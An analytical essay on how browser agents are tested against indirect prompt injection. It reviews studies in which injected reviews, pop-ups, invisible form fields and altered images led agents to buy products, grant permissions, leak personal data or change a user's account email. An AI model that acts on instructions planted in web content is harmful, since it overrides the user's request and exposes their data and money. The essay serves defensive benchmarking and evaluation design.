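Browser agents can follow injected requests that look routine. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text on a page led agents to authorize access that the user's task had never mentioned. Without a defense, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs. In 53 of those runs, the user's task only involved reading. In *Enmo Safety*, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every harmful request from three chat benchmarks but followed 8.0% of injected instructions. The exact rate is uncertain because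 there were so few test items, and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 18.5%.

Many prominent tests use only attacks with harmful goals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra also used harmful goals, including data theft and unauthorized transactions. Harmful goals are sensible for measuring serious damage, but models may score well on these tests by refusing harmful requests as well as by ignoring instructions from a web page.

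There is some evidence that explicit refusals account for little of agents' resistance to attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, while no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. But an agent that silently skips an instruction because it is harmful would look the same as one that ignores it because it came from a web page.

Refusals are also fragile protection. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) varied the wording of injection attempts that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused, over 3,274 runs. He concludes that tests with a single wording overestimate safety, because a small change can turn a refusal into compliance. The study is exploratory and the models are old, but the problem would affect any agent that relies on recognizing harm.

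### A test that would separate the two

A tester could isolate the effect of harm by changing only the injected request. For example, one version of a kettle review could contain an instruction to email a greeting to a certain address, and the other could contain an instruction to email a threat to the same address. The page, the review's position on it, the user's task, and the steps needed to send the email would all stay the same.

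If the agent followed a page's instruction to email a greeting in 30% of runs and a threat in 2%, most of its apparent resistance to the threat would come from refusing harmful requests. If it sent each in 2% of runs, it would be ignoring the page's instructions whether or not they were harmful. The tester should also have the user make both requests. Sending the greeting would show that the agent can send email, and refusing to send the threat would show that it recognizes the threat as harmful.

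Data theft would be a poor choice for this comparison, because whether sending personal data is harmful depends on who asks for it. A user may want the agent to give a shop their home address for a delivery, but giving the same address to an attacker is harmful. Refusal training may therefore give little protection against an attacker's requests for data, which could be one reason ChatGPT agent scored lower on data theft than on irrelevant instructions.

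No published benchmark appears to run the full comparison. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) supplies one part of it by using a language model to judge whether each attacker's goal is harmful. The model compares the goal with the intended response to the user's task, and a difference alone doesn't count as harm. Testers could use these labels to compare how often attacks with harmful and harmless goals succeed. If the harmful goals failed more often, the agent might be refusing them, but those goals might also take more steps or fit the user's task less well. The benchmark's definition of harm also includes giving the user misleading information, which an agent may not recognize as something to refuse.

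The benchmark BrowseSafe++ (Zhang et al., 2026) separates attacks that only change the agent's answer from those that make it change something in an application. After repeated revision, the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 40.57% of tasks with answer-only goals and 7.90% of tasks that required a change. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. These categories don't correspond to harmless and harmful attacks, since a false price comparison can cost the user money, while a newsletter subscription changes an account but does little damage. A test that counted only changes to applications would have made both models look much safer than they were.

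*AlignSentinel* (2026) pairs benign and malicious versions of the same tool response to the same user. However, it was built to test detectors, and the two versions differ in whether they contain an injected instruction that conflicts with the user's task, not in how harmful that instruction is.

*DTap* found that browser agents rarely followed instructions injected into product reviews when those instructions were harmful and unrelated to the user's task. The agents could have ignored them because they were harmful or because they were unrelated. An attacker can avoid both problems by writing an instruction that looks harmless and seems to be part of the task.

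## Instructions unrelated to the user's task and instructions that resemble it

An instruction unrelated to the user's request should be easier to ignore than one that looks like part of it. OpenAI's scores are consistent with this: ChatGPT agent's visual browser scored 95% on irrelevant instructions and 67% on active data theft. But those two tests differed in more than relevance. Studies that vary how closely an instruction resembles the user's task give better evidence.

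### An injected question and an injected haiku

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, made this comparison with eight models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2. Each model had to answer a question from a passage that stood in for a web search result. The researchers added an instruction to the end of the passage, where they had found that models were worst at ignoring it. In the main experiment, this instruction was a different question that the passage also answered. For comparison, they added requests unrelated to the passage, such as one for a haiku. The system prompt told the models to ignore any instructions in the search results.

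The researchers measured how much of its accuracy on the user's question each model lost:

performance drop rate = (accuracy without injection − accuracy with injection) ÷ accuracy without injection

A model that answered 80% of questions correctly on clean passages and 60% on injected ones would have a drop rate of 25%. Most of the eight models lost less accuracy to the unrelated requests than to the relevant questions. Relevance made little difference for the two smallest models, which had 7 billion parameters each.

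The likely reason is that irrelevance is itself a cue. The user's question makes a short answer about the passage more probable than a haiku. A model may also learn in training that an abrupt change of subject inside a document often marks an injection. Either way, it can ignore the haiku request without working out who wrote it.

Li and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but they suggest that the 7-billion-parameter models may have understood too little of the context for relevance to matter, which would be consistent with irrelevance being a cue. The two kinds of injection also differed in format. The prompt included four worked examples with short answers, and a second question called for the same kind of output, unlike a request for a haiku. This difference may explain some of the models' resistance to haikus.

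### Changing what the user asked for

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested browsing agents against AgentBait, their name for a kind of attack that uses deceptive web pages. They built pages for five everyday activities, including shopping and filling in surveys. On each page, they pressed the agent to do something risky, such as granting a permission, downloading a file, or revealing personal or financial details. Five open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempted 500 tasks each. On average, the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time.

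The researchers varied relevance through the user's prompt. The attacker's goal could conflict with the user's goal, seem consistent with it while going further than the user wanted, or match it. For example, a request for a bank card number goes too far when the user only wants to register for a website membership. A request for a national ID number matches the user's goal if the user is applying for a job and has agreed to provide the number. The prompts also contained background facts, such as a bank's real web domain, which some of the pages contradicted. The average success rates were:

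| Attacker's goal | Page contradicts the background facts | Page doesn't contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the user's goal | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Seems consistent with it | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Matches it | 81.0% | Not an attack |

Attacks that seemed consistent with the user's goal succeeded 19 or 20 points more often than those that conflicted with it. Contradicting the background facts changed the success rate by only 2 or 3 points. The agents were therefore much more sensitive to whether a request fit the task than to whether the page was believable.

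Even so, the agents took the risky action in more than half of the conflicting cases. In several of the published examples, the user had explicitly ruled out that action, for instance by asking the agent to browse product reviews without disclosing personal data. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that agents use irrelevance as a cue. The user asked the agent to register for a course, and the form ended with extra steps that served the attacker. The attack succeeded in 55.0% of runs when the page gave no introduction to these steps, 78.4% when it presented them as part of registering for the course the user wanted, and 48.4% when it named a different course.

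The percentages are consistent with 12 runs for each of the five agents, or 60 in total. If so, naming the wrong course stopped only 4 more attacks than having no introduction, which could easily be chance. The difference between naming the right course and the wrong one would be 18 runs, which is less likely to be chance. The logs also suggest that this larger difference is real, because the agents often justified the extra steps as necessary to complete the registration.

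Success also depended on how harmful the request was. Requests for sensitive data such as card numbers succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for requests to grant permissions. Wu and colleagues combined every kind of risky action with every level of consistency, so this difference is unlikely to explain the gaps between the rows of the table. Agents explicitly refused in 72.4% of the failed attacks, or about a quarter of all runs. Explicit refusals were far rarer in *INFUSE*, so their share of an agent's resistance seems to depend heavily on the test.

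### A review that recommends another product

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker's goal instead of the user's prompt. Their benchmark, StakeBench, uses a simulated online shop where the attacker can write only what a real reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product details. They tested two agent systems, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

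Of the 3,168 simulated attacks, 1,872 were indirect, meaning the instruction was in the shop's content. In the others, the researchers put the instruction directly in the user's prompt for comparison. Indirect attacks succeeded between 41.67% and 68.59% of the time, depending on the agent system and model. NanoBrowser had both the lowest rate, with GPT-5, and the highest, with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers then took an attack on a purchase and changed how far the injected goal was from what the user wanted. A review could push a different product from the same category, a product from another category, or an action that wasn't a purchase at all. They recorded how often the attack succeeded, and separately how often the user's own task went wrong:

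| Injected goal | Attack success, BrowserUse | Attack success, NanoBrowser | Task disrupted, BrowserUse | Task disrupted, NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy another product in the same category | 70.83% | 79.17% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Buy a product from another category | 30.56% | 27.78% | 9.72% | 12.50% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.56% | 27.78% | 27.78% | 48.61% |

BrowserUse would get a robustness score of 94% on the goals that weren't purchases and 29% on products from the same category. A GPT-5 judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and across the benchmark it agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of the runs they checked. Errors at that rate could obscure small differences, but probably not one this large.

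The unrelated goals rarely succeeded against BrowserUse, but they disrupted the user's task more often than the other goals did. With NanoBrowser, the task went wrong in almost half of the runs with unrelated goals. A robustness score that counts only the attacker's successes would not include these disruptions.

The high success rates for similar products are harder to interpret. In at least one of the purchase attacks, the user had told the agent that it could buy a different item if the reviews recommended one. An agent that bought the recommended product might have been using that discretion, not treating the review as a command. Wang and colleagues count this as a successful attack because only the injected review recommended that product. This is a reasonable measure of harm, since the attacker got the sale. But part of the gap between similar and dissimilar products may be due to the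 user's permission to buy a different item.

The wording of the user's prompt also affected the results when the injected text stayed the same. One purchase attack succeeded 77.78% of the time with the full user prompt, 65.97% without the permission to complete purchases using the saved account details, and 61.11% without the suggestion that the user was in a hurry. A tester who writes cautious user prompts will therefore find the agent more robust than one who writes the hurried requests that real shoppers might make.

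### The star rating and the starting page

An instruction can also fit or clash with what surrounds it on the page. Wang and colleagues tested this with a review meant to make the agent cancel a purchase. They kept the text the same and gave it either a low star rating, which matched its complaints, or a high one, which contradicted them. The attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 55.56% of runs with the low rating and 19.44% with the high one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 86.11% of runs with either rating.

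GPT-5 apparently treated the mismatch between the rating and the text as a warning sign. This offers little protection in practice, because reviewers choose both and can easily make them match. It matters more for testing, because a tester who pastes a hostile review into a page and leaves a five-star rating beside it could unknowingly cut GPT-5's attack success rate by almost two-thirds.

The point at which the agent meets the instruction matters as well. BrowserUse followed a purchase instruction in 70.8% of runs when it started from the shop's homepage and had to find the product first. When the researchers started it directly at the injected instruction, it did so in 97.2%. After reading the records of the runs, they concluded that the longer task mainly gave the agent more chances to fail before it reached the review. If it obeyed 97.2% of the injections it reached, then

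share of full runs that reached the injection = 70.8 ÷ 97.2 ≈ 73%

The remaining 27% of runs would count as resisted attacks even though the agent never read the instruction. A more reliable agent would reach the review more often, so its attack success rate could rise even if it treated the review the same way.

### Stray notes that nobody meant as an attack

Most of these results suggest that an instruction is easier to resist when it is less related to the user's task. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this with a test that has no attacker. Its benchmark, DistractionIF, gives a model a task such as translating a document or extracting names from it. The document contains three stray instructions of the sort people leave in emails, drafts and meeting notes. In one example, the model has to extract names, places and times from an incident report, to which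 a manager has added a note asking for numbered points in the weekly summary. The model should extract the details without numbering them.

A GPT-4o judge checks whether the model did the task, ignored each of the three stray instructions, and gave its output in the right form. The model passes only if it meets all five criteria. When the Qwen3 models ran without step-by-step reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 65.97% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion).

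The all-or-nothing rule makes the fall look steeper. If the five checks were independent and equally hard, a pass rate of 65.97% would mean passing about 92% of individual checks, and 37.6% would mean passing about 82%. That is still a real decline, and most measures of model ability move in the opposite direction.

Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of the conventional Qwen3 models, which went up to about 32 billion parameters. It raised the scores of three mixture-of-experts models, including the largest model. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The researchers note that they can't separate the effect of this design from that of size, because they had no conventional models as large.

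Their explanation is that larger models are better at finding possible requirements in a document and too ready to act on them. To test it, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model considers a text probable:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

They divided the perplexity of distracted answers by that of correct ones. A high ratio means the model assigns a much lower probability to the distracted answers. The ratio fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter one, so the larger model gave more similar probabilities to correct and distracted answers.

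One problem with this evidence is that the distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model and the correct ones from Gemini 3 Pro. Larger Qwen3 models may assign a higher probability to the distracted answers partly because a similar model wrote them. The researchers' training experiment also suggests that the ratio only partly explains the pass rates. Reinforcement learning to ignore stray instructions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 59% to 69%, slightly above the smallest model's, but its ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, still far below 2.24.

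Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2023, when the smallest models they tested were the least robust. The difference may come from the tests' designs. Li's injected question came at the end of the passage, so a weak model could fail by answering the last question it saw. The notes in DistractionIF are brief and indirect, so a weak model may pass because it doesn't recognize them as instructions.

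DistractionIF involves no browsing or actions, so its pass rates don't predict how often an agent would obey instructions on a web page. It shows, however, that harmless instructions are not necessarily easy to ignore. Many of its notes concern the format, length or style of the output, which almost any text task has. Unlike a request for a haiku, such a note doesn't change the subject, so the model has little or no irrelevance to alert it. A few of the notes try to override the task, but the rest are closer to task-related instructions than to the newsletter sign-up in the kettle example. An agent could score well on a test of "irrelevant instructions" because the test included only abrupt changes of subject.

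### Grading the instructions in a test set

A test set should therefore contain several degrees of relevance, with a separate result for each. Suppose the user asks an agent to buy the cheapest kettle and have it delivered. The set could include:

| Relation to the request | What the page tells the agent to do | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Subscribe to another site's newsletter | Disregard it |
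| Same shop, different activity | Post a review of the shop | Disregard it |
| Same activity, wrong result | Buy a more expensive kettle | Disregard it |
| Apparent step in the task | Enter an email password to confirm delivery | Disregard it |
| Real step in the task | Enter the delivery address at checkout | Follow it |

When results aren't reported separately for each type of injected goal, the overall score depends on how many cases of each type the test includes. Based on BrowserUse's success rates for the three injected goals in StakeBench, its robustness score would be about 85% if 80% of the cases had goals other than buying and 10% came from each of the two purchase groups. The score would fall to about 40% if 80% of the cases involved a product from the same category and 10% came from each of the other groups.

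The last row of the table is there because web pages contain many instructions that users want the agent to follow. For example, a checkout form has instructions to enter an address, choose a delivery date and accept the terms. An agent that ignored every instruction on a page would resist all the attacks in the other four rows, but it would also fail to buy the kettle. Testers should therefore report how often the agent follows legitimate instructions as well as how often it resists attacks.

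Wu and colleagues left out the combination that would measure this, a believable page whose request matches the user's goal, because it isn't an attack. They did test how defenses affect performance on 500 ordinary web tasks. The agents completed 81.7% of the tasks on average without a defense and 72.4% with AGrail, which checks each action against a list of safety rules. A drop like this shows that a defense interferes with ordinary tasks, but not whether the agent has stopped following legitimate instructions or is failing for some other reason.

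Testers could find out by keeping the page the same and changing the user's request, much as AgentBait did. If the user asks the agent to buy the kettle, it should enter the address at checkout. If the user asks only for the total price and the page already shows it, the agent should leave the form alone. An agent that fills in the form both times is taking its instructions from the page, and one that never fills it in is too cautious to be useful.

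Some cases have no obvious correct response. Wu and colleagues built a checker that compares each action with the user's request, and it let a malicious form field through when the user had said only to "complete the form". The user hadn't specified which details the agent could give away. A shopper who asks for whatever the reviews recommend has also given reviewers some influence over the purchase, and people may disagree about how much. Testers could ask several people to judge what each user has authorized, and report disputed cases separately from clear attacks.

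## How an instruction reaches the agent: page text, screenshots and hidden content

An injected instruction can affect an agent only if it gets from the web page into the model's context. Browsing software converts each page into something the model can read, and products do this differently. One conversion may keep a line of text that another drops, so the conversion can raise or lower a robustness score even if the model stays the same.

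### What the software passes to the model

Suppose a reviewer on the kettle page has written an instruction for AI agents. The shop's server sends the review to the browser as HTML, the code that describes the page's text, images, buttons and layout. The HTML also contains much that the page never displays, such as programmers' comments, labels for screen readers and invisible form fields. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) left full HTML out of its tests because full HTML uses far more tokens than the alternatives and quickly fills many models' context windows.

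Many agents that read text therefore get a shorter version of the page, such as its accessibility tree or a Markdown copy. The accessibility tree is a structured list of headings, links, buttons and fields that browsers build for screen readers. Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings and links. Both would normally keep the review, but whether they keep an invisible label depends on the conversion software.

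A screenshot leaves out HTML comments and invisible labels but includes pictures. Many agents use screenshots and text together. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot and click at coordinates, from browser-use agents, which also receive a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and fields. The labels in that list come from the page, so an attacker may be able to write some of them.

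Adding a second route doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to attack. In *It's a TRAP!*, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when the agent had only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also had screenshots. With so few runs, the true effect of adding screenshots could be anywhere from a fall of about 6 percentage points in the attack success rate to a rise of about 10. The agent also completed only about a tenth of its ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it wasn't capable enough to carry them out. Because the injected text was in the tree both times, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if screenshots replaced the tree.

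### What people, agents and filters can see

How an attacker shows or hides an instruction determines who can notice it:

| Attack | Person looking at the page | Agent that reads page text | Agent that reads screenshots | Filter that reads page text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly displayed instruction | Can see it | Can read it | Can read it | Can catch it |
| Instruction too faint to notice | Probably misses it | Can read it | May be able to read it | Can catch it |
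| Instruction only in the code | Can't see it | Can read it if the conversion keeps it | Can't see it | Can catch it if its version of the page includes it |
| Image altered without words | Sees an ordinary image | Doesn't receive the image | May change its choice because of it | Has no text to find |

The last row describes a different kind of attack from the others. *SnapGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for agents that work only from screenshots, distinguishes instructions written into the displayed page, which a person could read if they looked, from small changes to an image's pixels, which contain no readable text.

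Some attacks don't fit a single row of the table. People and screenshot agents can read words an attacker puts in an image, but a text filter will miss them unless the image also has a text description. People may also miss an openly displayed instruction, since many use an agent to avoid looking at the page themselves.

A filter also checks only the version of the page it receives. If it reads Markdown while the agent works from screenshots, it checks different content from what the agent acts on.

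### Pop-ups in plain sight

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) tested instructions visible on screen by adding clickable pop-ups to what the agents saw. The agents ran on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had 50 tasks on a simulated desktop computer and 72 on simulated websites. Some agents received only screenshots, while others received the accessibility tree and screenshots with numbered labels on the clickable elements.

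On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. The share of tasks they completed fell from about 35% to about 18%, a relative drop of 47%. The clicks had no effect, because the researchers ignored them instead of opening a malicious page, but many agents used up their limit of 15 or 30 steps clicking pop-ups.

The 86% describes an unusually well-informed attacker, one who knew the user's request, the pop-up's position on the screen and how the agent's software worked. The researchers then changed one part of the pop-up at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on the websites. The share of steps with a click was:

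| Pop-up | Screenshots only, desktop | Screenshots and text, desktop | Screenshots and text, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Guesses the user's request from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Shows a fake virus warning instead | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Doesn't state its own position | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Has no text description in the accessibility tree | Not applicable | 68.1% | 42.9% |

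Removing the text description reduced clicks by 24 percentage points on the desktop and 19 on the websites, even though the picture on the screen stayed the same. Part of the attack had therefore been reaching the model through text that a person would not normally see.

The virus warning made almost no difference when the desktop agent worked from screenshots alone, but it cut clicks by more than a third when the agent also received the warning as text. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that the models' safety training, which mostly used text, worked better on a warning given as text than on one shown in a screenshot.

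When the screenshot-only agent wasn't given the pop-up's position, it clicked the pop-up in only 11.3% of steps, because it had trouble working out where to click. The other agents avoided this problem because they had numbered labels. The low rate reflects a lack of capability, so a newer model that is better at locating buttons would lose the protection.

### Comparing computer-use and browser-use agents

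*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also showed its injected instructions on the page, but the text was in the page's HTML as well. Its 306 test cases used copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The instructions appeared in pop-up advertisements on the first three sites and in messages or emails on the other two. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. The majority vote matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions.

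The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet both as a computer-use agent, which worked from screenshots, and as a browser-use agent, which could also use the page's structure:

| Site | Computer-use: attempted | Computer-use: completed | Browser-use: attempted | Browser-use: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% | 31.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Booking.com | 59.4% | 36.7% | 100% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 19.4% | 16.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
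| Messenger | 59.0% | 46.2% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Email | 38.5% | 37.2% | 41.7% | 36.7% |

On the three sites with pop-ups, the browser-use agent obeyed nearly every time and the computer-use agent much less often. On Messenger the computer-use agent obeyed more often, and on email the two obeyed about equally often. The Messenger percentages appear to come from only 13 cases for the computer-use agent and 10 for the browser-use agent, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

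These results can't show which route is safer. The two agents were tested on different cases, and the computer-use agent's cases generally involved files or commands on the user's machine. Only the computer-use agent had Anthropic's extra defenses against prompt injection. Either difference could explain the gap on the shopping and news sites.

The differences between sites are also hard to interpret because the user's task changed along with the channel, so an apparent difference between pop-ups and emails could come from the task. In a separate test on the email client, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.67% of the attacks when the user asked it to reply to emails and 16.67% when the user asked for a summary.

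Many agents attempted attacks that they didn't complete. GPT-4o, running as a browser-use agent on the BBC copy, attempted 94.7% of the malicious tasks and completed 49.1%. Its robustness score would be 51% if only completed attacks counted as failures, but 5% if all attempts did. An incomplete attack can still do damage, because the agent may carry out part of the malicious task. In some Claude runs, for example, it uploaded a file but didn't go on to delete it.

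### Instructions that the screen doesn't show

An attacker who controls a page's code can hide an instruction from both people and screenshots. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SeeAct, a research agent that handles each action in two stages. In the first stage, the model sees only the screenshot and describes the next action, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. In the second, it also receives the page's code and picks the element to use.

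The researchers added misleading, completely transparent form fields to copies of real web pages. They tested 177 steps in which the user's task involved personal data. When the task called for entering a name, for example, the agent first looked at a screenshot, which appeared normal, and correctly decided to enter the name. In the second stage, it read the hidden label in the page's code and often chose the invisible field, which sent the name to the attacker.

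With GPT-4V as the model, the attack stole the data in 70% of steps when it used the most effective combination of field design and position. The same design averaged 38% across eight positions and succeeded in only 4% of steps at the very bottom of the page.

Liao and colleagues then tried to steal the user's entire request, such as a flight booking with the dates, the route and an email address. This never worked with transparent elements, because the agent decides what to type in the first stage, when it has only the screenshot, and the instruction didn't appear there. When the opacity was raised to 20%, making the text faintly visible, GPT-4V gave away the full request in up to 16% of steps. The two other models still never did, probably because they were worse at reading and following text in images.

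The same agent could therefore score very differently on equally invisible elements. It would score 100% in a test of stealing the full request, but could score as low as 30% in a test of stealing specific personal data. The first score would reflect which stage of the agent received the page's code and would not measure whether the model could recognize an attack.

This attacker needs more access than someone who posts a review. Liao and colleagues assume a dishonest website developer, or an honest one who unknowingly used a contaminated software library. They acknowledge that such an attacker could already use older methods to steal what visitors type into the site. Stealing the full request (the 16% result) is therefore the newer threat, because the user gives that request to the agent and never types it into the page.

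The attack left few signs. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged none of the altered pages, because the additions were mostly ordinary sentences with no recognizably malicious code. Transparent elements still take up space, so a carelessly placed one leaves a gap that an attentive person might spot. But the attack removed them after the theft, and the agent usually carried on with the user's task.

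Liao and colleagues point out that defending an agent by deleting all transparent elements from a page before the agent reads it could break the page, because many legitimate elements start out transparent and then fade into view. Most of the products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested didn't read hidden elements at all. A test built around hidden elements would give those products a high score without testing how their models respond to instructions.

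### Images altered without words

Altered images can also mislead agents that read screenshots. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WebMirage, a method that alters a product photo or profile picture so that an agent picks that listing over its competitors. Each color value in the image can change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 6%. The picture looks much the same to a person, and neither the image nor the page's code contains an added instruction.

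The method exploits how these agents choose what to click. The software labels the elements on a page, the model outputs one of the labels, and a program extracts that label and clicks the matching element. Han and colleagues had full access to the models' parameters, so they could calculate which small pixel changes would make a model more likely to output the label of the attacker's listing. They repeated the calculation over many page layouts, because a listing's label and neighbors can change each time the page loads.

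They tested four agent configurations on 2,250 tasks, covering 13 public websites and a simulated shop. On the public sites, they swapped the image only inside their own browser, so no real visitor saw it. They kept only tasks that the agent had completed with the original image while choosing a different listing, which means that every success was a changed choice. The table gives the share of attacked steps in which the agent clicked the attacker's listing:

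| Agent | EIA | VWA-Adv | Chameleon | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena agent with accessibility tree | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena agent with numbered screenshot | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |

VWA-Adv and Chameleon are earlier methods that also alter images. If tested with only the three older methods, every one of these agents would have scored above 80% for robustness, but with WebMirage the scores fall to between 4% and 15%.

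EIA's success rate here was far below the 70% in its original study. Han and colleagues had to change the attack's goal from filling in a form to selecting a listing, and they ran it on different models. Its success rate evidently depends heavily on what the attacker wants and which agent is the target.

When SeeAct worked through whole tasks from the user's first request, it ended up with the attacker's product, booking or service provider in 86.9% of the attacked runs.

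Defenses designed for other attacks helped little. Without any defense, the attack's average success rate was 91.9%. With WebSentinel, which checks for injected text, it was 86.5%. It stayed at 91.9% with WebGuard, which rates how risky each action is, since clicking on a product is an ordinary action for a shopping agent. Compressing the images lowered the rate to 75.2%. Adding heavy visual noise lowered it to 45.7%, but with that noise the agents could complete only 58.5% of the same tasks even when there was no attack.

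These results come from small open-weight models, mostly from 2023 or 2024, whose parameters anyone can download. An image made for one model worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on other model families. Han and colleagues did not test the attack on the closed models behind products such as ChatGPT agent. The threat is most immediate for developers who build agents on public models. The success rate could be much lower for closed products, but tests with written instructions can't establish that.

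### Detecting the same attack in different versions of a page

In all these studies, something else changed along with the route, such as the attacker's goal or the test cases. The BrowseSafe++ benchmark, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, allows a cleaner comparison. It provides each page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and the researchers checked that the injection appeared in all four. Most of the injections come from real websites. Each attacked page also has a clean copy, so the benchmark also measures false alarms.

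The researchers asked general-purpose models whether each page contained an injection. This tests detection, but a model that detects an instruction may still follow it when working as an agent.

For GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the published figures are enough to work out how often detection depended on the version of the page. Half of the test pages contained an attack, so

share of attacks caught = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false alarm rate

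This gives 73.6% for HTML, 62.0% for Markdown and 73.7% for the accessibility tree. The model caught 87.68% of attacks in at least one of the three, and 18.49% of those in only one. The three rates add up to about 209%, which counts each attack once for every version in which the model caught it. The shares must therefore be roughly:

| Text versions in which the model caught the attack | Share of attacks |
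|---|---|
| All three | 50% |
| Two | 21% |
| One | 16% |
| None | 12% |

For more than a third of the attacks, the verdict changed with the format even though the injected words stayed the same. Some of this may be chance, since a model can also give different verdicts on a borderline page when given the same version twice. But the effect also varied with the type of attack. Detection in Markdown dropped by about 14 to 16 percentage points for some types, including attempts to give the agent a new role, and by only 4 points for explicit commands to ignore previous instructions.

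A developer could run the detector on all three versions of a page and block the page if it flags any of them. With GPT-OSS, this would catch 14 percentage points more attacks than running it on the best single version. It would also block at least 35% of harmless pages, because that was the model's false alarm rate on the accessibility tree alone.

Stronger models can be much more consistent. GPT-6 Astra caught 96% to 97% of attacks in each of the three text versions, with false alarm rates of 14% to 15%. Chen and colleagues tested only smaller general-purpose models on screenshots, and the results varied widely. The table compares each model's best text version with the screenshot, using the same formula for the share of attacks caught:

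| Model | Attacks caught in text | False alarms in text | Attacks caught in screenshots | False alarms in screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90% | 26% | 83% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 67% | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 39% | 25% | 7% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did nearly as well with screenshots as with text. GPT-5.4 nano missed three-quarters of the attacks in screenshots, but it also raised far fewer false alarms than with text, so it may have become less likely to flag anything, as well as worse at finding injections. Its text results are a poor guide to how it would perform with a screenshot agent.

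A small detector that the researchers trained on screenshots did much better, with accuracy above 93% and a false alarm rate of 6%. So detectors can catch attacks in screenshots, at least when the attacks resemble the training data.

BrowseSafe++ kept only attacks that appeared in every version of a page, so it can't show how often a conversion removes an instruction. When an injection failed this check, the researchers moved it to another part of the page and tried again. About 30% of the pages from real websites dropped out at this stage, which also checked that the clean copies looked harmless. The benchmark probably underrepresents instructions that exist only in a page's code. By the researchers' labels, only about 8% of the injections were in places such as comments, hidden text and invisible form fields.

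### Testing each route separately

For instructions that exist only in the code, the conversion may matter as much as the model. If nothing else stops the attack,

attack success rate = share of instructions that reach the model × share of those that the agent carries out

Suppose an agent's software removes 60% of hidden instructions before they reach the model, and the model follows 10% of those it receives. Since 40% get through, the attack success rate is 4% and the robustness score is 96%. If the developer then passes the model every label in the page's code to improve navigation, all the hidden instructions reach it and the score drops to 90%, although the model hasn't changed.

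Testers can separate the two causes by saving what the model received at each step and checking whether the instruction was there. They should also run the same attack through each route the product uses and publish a score for each. OpenAI published separate scores for ChatGPT agent's two browsers, but they came from different test cases. Because the agent chooses a browser for each page, an attacker who designs the page may be able to influence the choice, for example by putting important content behind buttons that only the visual browser handles well. An average of the two scores would then overstate the agent's security, because the attacker could steer it to the weaker browser.

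## What counts as a successful attack

An agent that has read an injected instruction can ignore it, start to follow it and then stop, or carry it out in full. Testers have to decide which of these counts as a successful attack, and their choice can change the attack success rate from 0% to more than 50% for the same runs.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) describes an attack that succeeded at every stage. The user had asked an agent running on GPT-4o to upvote a post on a copy of Reddit. The post contained a false claim that voting had moved to another page. The agent clicked the link in the post, which led to the user's account settings, then replaced the user's email address with the attacker's and saved the change.

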